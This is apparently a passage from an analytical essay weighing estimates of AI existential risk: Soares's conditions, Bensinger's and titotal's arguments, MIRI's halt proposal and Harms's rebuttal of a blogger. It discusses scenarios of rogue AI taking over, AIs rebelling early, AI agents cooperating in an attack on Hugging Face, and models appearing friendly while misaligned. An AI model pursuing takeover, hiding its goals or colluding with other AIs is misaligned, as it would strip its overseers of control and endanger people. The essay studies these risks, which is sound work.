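| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Soares's total | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 90% |

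The pessimist's probability of doom, for example, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The philosophers also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding. They put this pessimist's probability of doom at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

They conclude that it is hard to justify a risk estimate below about 5%. Someone who gives the first two layers together an 80% chance of preventing powerful AI must also give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working to get the risk down to 5%.

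People who assign moderate probabilities will get very different answers from this list and from Soares's. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom is 6%. If each of sixteen independent conditions has a 50% chance of holding, and survival needs them all, the chance of doom is 99.998%. A chance of doom of about 90% follows from giving each layer a 2.6% chance of working, which sounds extreme, or from giving each of Soares's conditions an 87% chance of holding, which sounds generous.

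One layer can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety work should aim to make accidents lead to bans, and that people who take this seriously may have reason to prefer rules that punish companies after an accident over rules that prevent one. They admit that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident suggests that people can be alarmed even when nobody is hurt, which weakens the case for allowing more accidents.

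### One tree for both lists

Neither list is complete, because some ways to survive need several things to go right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) allows for this with a tree of outcomes for AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. Humanity survives if such AI doesn't arrive, if it arrives but doesn't take over the important decisions, or if it takes over and is both aligned and able to correct its goals later. With every branch at 50%, doom is 19% likely. If either of the last two conditions were enough alone, the figure would be 6.25%, as in the four-layer model.

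A fuller tree can include Soares's conditions. Humanity survives if at least one of these is true:

- Nobody builds AGI, because the science is too hard *or* something such as whole-brain emulation comes first.
- A halt holds: governments agree to it *and* can check that everyone complies *and* keep it going.
- Developers build AGI safely: the world *and* the research *and* the organisation all meet Soares's conditions.
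- A misaligned AGI tries to take over and fails, *and* people prevent every later attempt from succeeding.

Soares's list breaks down the branch on which developers build AGI safely, and some of its conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, Soares wrote that alignment research must be easy to divide among people, need little serial work, or have plenty of time.

Two people can agree on how likely his conditions are to be met and still disagree on how likely ruin is. In this invented example, both give the conditions a 5% chance. Each figure assumes that the branches above it have failed.

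| Branch | Pessimist | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 1% | 10% |
| A halt holds | 20% × 40% × 25% = 2% | 50% × 60% × 70% = 21% |
| Soares's conditions hold | 5% | 5% |
| A rogue AGI fails, and so do later ones | 5% × 20% = 1% | 80% × 50% = 40% |
| Chance of ruin | 91% | 41% |

The critic can concede everything Soares says about alignment research and company politics, because most of the gap between the critic's and the pessimist's estimates comes from the chance of surviving a rogue AGI. If the pessimist raised only that chance, from 1% to 40%, the pessimist's estimate of the chance of ruin would fall to 55%.

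### Would an early rogue AI win?

This was the premise that titotal found missing from the 2022 post. Bensinger's main evidence in reply was how quickly computers overtook people at Go. He also argued, in the comments under Soares's post, that a mind with 200 slots of working memory could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in view at once. Such a mind, he said, could easily find whole fields of science that a network of people with calculators would struggle to discover. By "early" AGI he usually meant any system built within five years of when developers could first build one that did all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science. His claim could therefore hold even if the first AGI was too weak to win, as long as one of its successors in those five years was strong enough.

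In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger added that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AGI to outperform people quickly. He also noted that developing a capable model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained an AGI could run a great many copies on the same chips.

Go is a limited model of an AI takeover. Both players see the whole board and have almost equal resources, and AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself for three days. An AI planning a takeover would start with few resources of its own, couldn't see everything its opponents were doing, and would have no realistic way to rehearse.

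In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubted that people's power comes from individual intelligence. She compared a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant John von Neumann worked on it. She argued that an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person similarly shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society's weapons research. It might also lack legal rights, wages and people's trust, and its opponents would have their own AI tools.

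But Grace guessed that AIs would easily beat people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so she thought they were probably at least as likely to outperform humans as the usual argument implies. Her earlier point is an objection to the idea that one AI slightly more intelligent than a person would win quickly. It is a much weaker objection when a million copies work together, which the computing power Bensinger described would make possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already cooperated in this way on a small scale.

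titotal later made a fuller case in *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*. To cause extinction, an AI has to be both motivated to take over and capable of it. If it is motivated but not capable, its attack fails and humanity gets a warning shot. titotal expects AIs to remain incapable for a very long time, because people have all the resources and can delete an AI whenever they like until it rebels. Some AIs may also rebel too early. One that waits to grow stronger may find that a newer AI with different goals has overtaken it, so it may gamble on a poor chance.

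A failed takeover attempt by an AI could make a later takeover less likely. titotal imagines a rogue AI that kills ten million people before somebody stops it. Governments would then tighten security and far more money would go into safety research, so the next AI would find a takeover harder and would be less likely to want one. A commenter gave the usual reply that if one AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answered that the difficulty of taking over might rise faster than AI's abilities. For example, if a thousand equally powerful safe AIs were ready to fight each new rogue, it wouldn't matter how powerful they all became.

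However, developers could build those thousand safe AIs only if they had largely solved alignment, so this defence can't save a world where alignment has failed. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* also raises the possibility that even people with safe AIs would lose if they used only AIs that follow simple orders, rather than letting AIs run the whole war at superhuman speed. If they did let AIs run the war, they might win and still have handed over control.

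Another commenter doubted that early rebellions would help at all, reasoning that an AI would gamble early only if it expected stronger AIs soon. Humanity would then already be about to lose if those AIs were misaligned, or about to win if they were aligned. The commenter's one exception was that people might act extremely quickly on the warning. Governments responded slowly to Hugging Face, which gives little reason to count on that.

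titotal was right that the premise needs its own probability. A first attempt by an AI not far beyond human ability could well fail. It is much less likely that every attempt will fail for as long as developers keep building stronger systems, unless the failures lead people to change what they build.

### What separates a catastrophe from extinction?

A takeover attempt could also do enormous damage without destroying humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost their influence over the future and any realistic way to get it back. None of these follows automatically from a disaster, even one that kills billions.

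People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors of an initial catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, since they might keep enough knowledge and organisation to do so. Even if they hadn't recovered by a particular date, they might still recover later.

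Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk as the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it leads to one of the three outcomes, plus the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. They give no figures, but if, for example, a catastrophe were 50% likely and had a 40% chance of leading to one of these outcomes, and there were a further 10% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total risk would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1, or 30%.

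The distinction helps Soares's critics less than it might seem. Ruin includes permanent disasters short of extinction, so an AI could cause ruin without killing everyone. The survivors' prospects also depend on the cause of the disaster. A failed power grid does no further harm once people have adapted, but an AI that had taken control would still be there and might have a use for the land and energy that the survivors needed. Being scattered around the world might then only delay their deaths.

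Gradual disempowerment is a particular problem for optimists because it would involve no attack to defeat and perhaps no accident alarming enough to bring about a ban. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they had lost the skills to manage without it. They might keep the legal right to switch it off but have no workable way to replace it.

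### A halt to development

A halt to AGI development, which MIRI later adopted as its policy, would remove most of Soares's conditions while it lasted. If nobody is building AGI, nobody needs to recognise a fake alignment solution, protect a lead or find a use for the first system. But governments would have to be able to detect cheating, developers would have to comply, and the halt would have to last long enough.

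Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Large models need specialised chips that are scarce and very hard to make, and Cappelen and colleagues point to proposals for monitoring how buyers use them. A stricter rule would ban factories from making such powerful chips. But as Yudkowsky warned, better software keeps reducing the computing power a dangerous system needs. If the requirement halved every year, a limit on computing power that was just strict enough at the start would have to be about a thousand times lower ten years later. Governments would probably have to restrict research on algorithms too, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

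Anyone banning AI would also have to decide what to forbid. Cappelen and colleagues consider allowing present systems but banning AGI, and worry that the line between them is fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning or on programming languages would be clearer, but people would have to give up far more.

Governments might be tempted to cheat on a halt because the winner of a race to build powerful AI might gain vast rewards while everyone shares the risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity might give up such AI entirely if the risk of extinction couldn't be reduced to zero, but no such planner is in charge. How tempted a government is to cheat depends on how dangerous it believes its own project is. A government that saw a 90% chance of the project killing its citizens would have little reason to race in secret, whereas one that put the risk at 5% might think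 the rewards were worth it. A halt would therefore be much easier to keep among governments that accepted something like Soares's argument. The Trump administration's resistance to slowing down suggests that it doesn't accept such an argument.

How long a halt must last depends on its purpose. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, and they concede that none of their precedents has lasted nearly that long. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and accidents at nuclear power stations made new reactors much harder to build, but all of this happened within the last century. Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet governments haven't banned them. If a halt had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 60% chance of lasting 25, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

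After a 25-year halt, somebody would still have to build an AGI safely, and humanity would face Soares's conditions again. Several would be easier to meet, because researchers would have had time for work that adding people can't speed up, and whole-brain emulation would have had longer to arrive before AGI. Others could be harder, because many more organisations might be able to build AGI if chips and algorithms had kept improving during the halt, and each of them would have to be careful.

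## How did MIRI restate the argument after 2022?

MIRI's researchers continued to argue after July 2022 that AI ruin was likely, but without Soares's sixteen conditions. Rob Bensinger wrote two shorter versions of the case in 2023. MIRI's governance team published a policy agenda in May 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that September.

### Bensinger's two versions

In April 2023, Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applied Soares's terms to the narrower question of how long AI would stay near human ability once it could do science as well as people. He called rapid superhuman ability disjunctive because he expected any one of AI's advantages to make it far more capable than humans. AI would stay near human level long enough for people to adjust only if none of these advantages was enough, so he called that outcome conjunctive.

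If an AI had four such advantages, and each independently had a 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough is about 94%. The advantages aren't independent, though, because a chip shortage would limit several at once. The claim also covers only what happens after AI matches people at science, so gradual progress up to that point is not much evidence against it. Bensinger noted that even Christiano did not expect AI to stay at that level for long. As Bensinger understood him, Christiano was betting that AI would take decades to get there, but Christiano's 2026 warnings largely undercut that prediction.

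The same post repeats Soares's broader claim that many paths lead to disaster for every path to a good outcome. But Bensinger didn't consider this "a knock-down argument" on its own. He pointed out that NASA's launches usually succeed, although many things have to go right at once. He thought the framing mainly made it clearer how anyone could rationally reach a high estimate. However, NASA got its record partly by learning from disasters. *Will there be warning shots?* explains that NASA's engineers understood their rocket well enough to find out why Apollo 1 had caught fire and to change their methods.

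Bensinger also answered people who say that the future is too hard to predict to justify such pessimism. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply that uncertainty doesn't push the odds towards even, just as knowing nothing about a lottery doesn't give someone a 50% chance of winning it. If all arguments about the future are unreliable, Yudkowsky said, we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no random arrangement has people in it.

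Aryeh Englander, who was questioning Yudkowsky, meant instead the chance that Yudkowsky's whole picture was wrong. He said that other informed people thought the risk was much lower. Yudkowsky replied that there would be many such people however doomed the world was, so their existence shouldn't reassure anyone.

That is a fair reason not to settle the question by counting how many people hold each view, but one still has to give the optimists' arguments some weight. Suppose that ruin is 95% likely if MIRI's view is right and 10% likely if a rival view is. The overall probability of ruin then stays above 90% only if one gives the rival view less than a 6% chance of being right.

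A month later the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a standard version of the argument with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger supplied one in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people hadn't actually reached this view by deduction, and that his colleagues hadn't endorsed his wording. The argument is about "STEM-level" AGI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. It has five premises:

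1. Without alignment breakthroughs, the strong default is that such AIs will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival as an end.
2. Without alignment breakthroughs, the strong default is that they won't value it.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, the strong default is that developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
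4. If such breakthroughs very probably won't come before STEM-level AGI, then, given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill all humans.
5. They very probably won't come in time.

The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone. The argument reaches it through a chain of premises, the form that Soares had criticised in Carlsmith's report, so a critic needs to refute only one of them. If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. For that chance to reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of more than 97%.

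Bensinger saw that somebody might accept three strong defaults and still deny that they add up to "very likely". He said he could switch to a probabilistic argument, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make the fourth premise true. The stipulation would make the first three premises harder to accept.

The words about breakthroughs still cover Soares's research conditions and some of his conditions on the world, but his points about managers, leaks and splits are gone. The third premise adds the claim that an early AGI could kill everyone, which titotal had found missing in 2022. Bensinger wrote that the argument rests mostly on how difficult and unfamiliar alignment and deployment are, rather than on strong claims about society. He admitted that he was unusually pessimistic about governments, but thought his expectation of sudden gains in AI ability mattered more. Soares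 had attributed the correlation between his conditions to humanity's general incompetence. Evidence that people are coping better than expected would therefore weaken Bensinger's version less than Soares's, but evidence that AI improves gradually would weaken it more.

### One easy call

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reduced the argument further, to the thesis that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the claim that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default as the one "easy call" among many hard ones. The hard calls include predicting whether anyone will build it soon.

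Most of the 2022 conditions don't matter to a claim of this kind. It covers every possible builder, which implies that even a company with honest managers, tight security and a three-year lead would kill everyone if it used today's methods. The lead would help only if the company used it to find much better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction*, on the book's website, that the book is meant to stand alone and cover "the entire core argument", so they evidently think the core can be stated this briefly.

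Reviewers disagree about how many claims the book's thesis depends on. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, treats the alignment problem as the central argument and complains that the book supports it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, finds three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The thesis mostly sets the third aside, because it assumes that somebody has built such a system with roughly current methods. It still depends on its central claim, that alignment is hard, and on a second, that a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

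An example from the book's online material, which Harms quotes, illustrates the central claim. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, so the developers can't tell from the paintwork which one the AI has. A much more intelligent AI could pursue each motive in a different way, and few of those ways would have much to do with barns. There are still many ways to fail, but they are now the motives that training might produce, whereas in 2022 they were the mistakes that people might make.

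*The statement “IABIED” is true*, a defence of the book, maintains that the book's core claim would still hold even if more than 95% of its specific arguments were wrong. This could be right about the difficulty of alignment, which one good argument may be enough to establish. But the core claim also requires that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and if all the arguments for that failed, arguments about alignment could not replace them.

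MIRI's headline estimate has also become conditional. In *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Soares's 2022 figure had no such condition. Someone who expects governments to act and the action to work could accept the new estimate and still think survival more likely than not.

### Halting instead of winning

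MIRI began shifting from technical research to policy and public communication in mid-2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) give the views of its Technical Governance Team, not necessarily those of the whole institute. They treat loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and mostly refer readers elsewhere for the reasons. They mainly propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. They expect governments will eventually need to use it for a Halt, which might last decades.

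Something like Soares's list turns up in their case against the best-known alternative, in which the US government races to build superintelligence first and then uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher name seven failures, any one of which would stop the project from achieving its goals:

- The American lead is too short.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
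- The race leads to war.
- Hardware or software holds progress back.
- The AI is misaligned.
- The AI doesn't give the United States a decisive advantage.
- The government uses it to seize power, or can't use it at all for political reasons.

The 2022 argument already included the short lead and the misalignment. It also covered an AI that gives no decisive advantage, since such an AI can't perform a pivotal act. War and the seizure of power are new. If each of the seven failures had an independent 10% chance, the project would succeed about 48% of the time. But not all of the other 52% would be ruin. If the hardware proved inadequate, for example, the United States would have wasted a great deal of money, but everyone would still be alive. Barnett and Scher say only that "many" of the seven would cause catastrophic harm.

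The case for a halt follows fairly directly from the view that the sixteen conditions are out of reach. On that view, any plan in which a company or government soon builds AGI will fail, and running the project better raises the odds only slightly. People can still change whether and when anyone builds AGI. A halt would serve the purpose MIRI once assigned to a pivotal act, but governments would agree to it before AGI was built, so it wouldn't require a trustworthy AGI. It would also allow more time for alignment research, which Barnett and Scher think may take decades.

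The argument also requires that a halt, even if unlikely, be easier to achieve than the old list. If building AGI safely had a 2% chance of working and a lasting halt had a 15% chance, the halt would be a much better bet, although humanity would still probably lose. But MIRI's hopes now depend on governments, the institutions it trusted least. In 2022, Soares doubted that even a warning shot would move them to do anything as difficult as a halt.

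Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan assumes countries can agree on a halt and enforce it, which are two of the things a halt would require. They call winning over the main decision-makers the hardest hurdle. They cite as precedents the treaty banning biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they concede that past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful well before the point where they think progress must stop.

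MIRI's immediate request is smaller: that governments start building the means to halt AI development and decide later whether to use it. Supporting this doesn't require accepting MIRI's probabilities. A person who puts the risk of ruin at 5% could support it, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorists and the spread of weapons.

### A count that comes to 2.6%

Harms was answering a philosophy blogger who had reviewed the book and thought its authors were far too confident. In the review, the blogger lists five things that might save us and estimates the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed. The last column below is calculated from those estimates.

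| What might save us | Chance that it does | Chance that ruin is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them well enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss makes people shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The multiplication is correct: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger puts the chance of other AI catastrophes at about 8%. The review calls a risk like 2.6% insane, and Harms praises it for saying so.

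Alignment, covered in the second and third rows, accounts for about 82 of the 97 percentage points of survival. If the figures in both rows fell from 70% to 10%, with the others unchanged, the chance of ruin would be 23%.

Harms first objects to what the number measures. The book predicts what will happen *if* somebody builds superintelligence, and it recommends a ban. The blogger counts bans as reasons for a low estimate in the first row, which includes a global ban, and in the fourth. Harms regards much of this as agreement with the book. He has a point, and leaving out those two rows corrects for it. The chance of ruin is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is nearly three times the original figure but still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

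Harms also says that the book's thesis is a claim about the world, separate from how confident anyone should be in it. This distinction doesn't help much, because somebody who thinks there is a 7% chance that everyone will die thinks the thesis is probably false.

The rest of his rebuttal accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. Each figure was supposed to assume that the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms found places where the blogger didn't apply that assumption. By the third row, ordinary training has failed to align the AI, yet the blogger's reasons for hope there include steering the AI with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are versions of the method that failed. Lowering the third figure from 70% to 40% would double the total to about 5%. Harms would merge the two rows into one, which would need a 91% chance that alignment succeeds,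 and that looks much bolder than 70% twice.

A reader pointed out that the blogger had probably used "training on human feedback" to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that, if so, much of his criticism of that technique might not apply. But if the second row covers all current methods, even less is left for the third row.

Harms then broke the fourth row into five steps. For a near miss to save us, he wrote, the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together against it, they have to win, and they then have to ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, that gives about 33% instead of 60%. But he makes the same mistake about survival that he accused the blogger of making about ruin, because his five steps are correlated. People frightened enough to band together are also more likely to insist on a ban. The change would also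 raise the total probability of ruin only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

He also thought the table left out some routes to ruin. Even if most AIs were aligned, a single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might gradually lose out to AI in economic competition, without any attack. Or somebody might use an obedient AI to make a plague. Harms counts this last case in the book's favour because everyone would still be dead. Soares's 90% figure excluded misuse, so Harms is defending a broader claim, as he partly admits in a footnote.

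Harms replaces the five rows with two questions: will anyone build superintelligence, and if so, will it turn out fine? This makes it harder to lower the resulting probability by adding stages, but Harms doesn't assign a probability to either question. He says only that anyone who gives ruin less than 5%, if superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. Under the same condition, the blogger's figure is 2.9%, or 7.2% if the later ban is also left out.

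Each side only partly addresses the other's choice of what to list. The blogger assumes that any one of the five safeguards is enough and defends multiplying their failures, but doesn't address Soares's claim that survival needs many things at once. Harms shows that some of the safeguards have requirements of their own. For instance, an alignment method must arrive in time, and developers must use it in every AI that matters, even if it puts them at a disadvantage in a race. These are Soares's earlier conditions, combined in one row. But Harms doesn't show that they are unlikely to be met, and the row's 70% could still be right if they are easy to meet or strongly correlated.

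Harms thinks the central disagreement is over whether current models are aligned, which neither list can settle. The blogger believes that models like Claude are already aligned and that the danger is that later ones could go wrong. Harms believes that no existing model is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.
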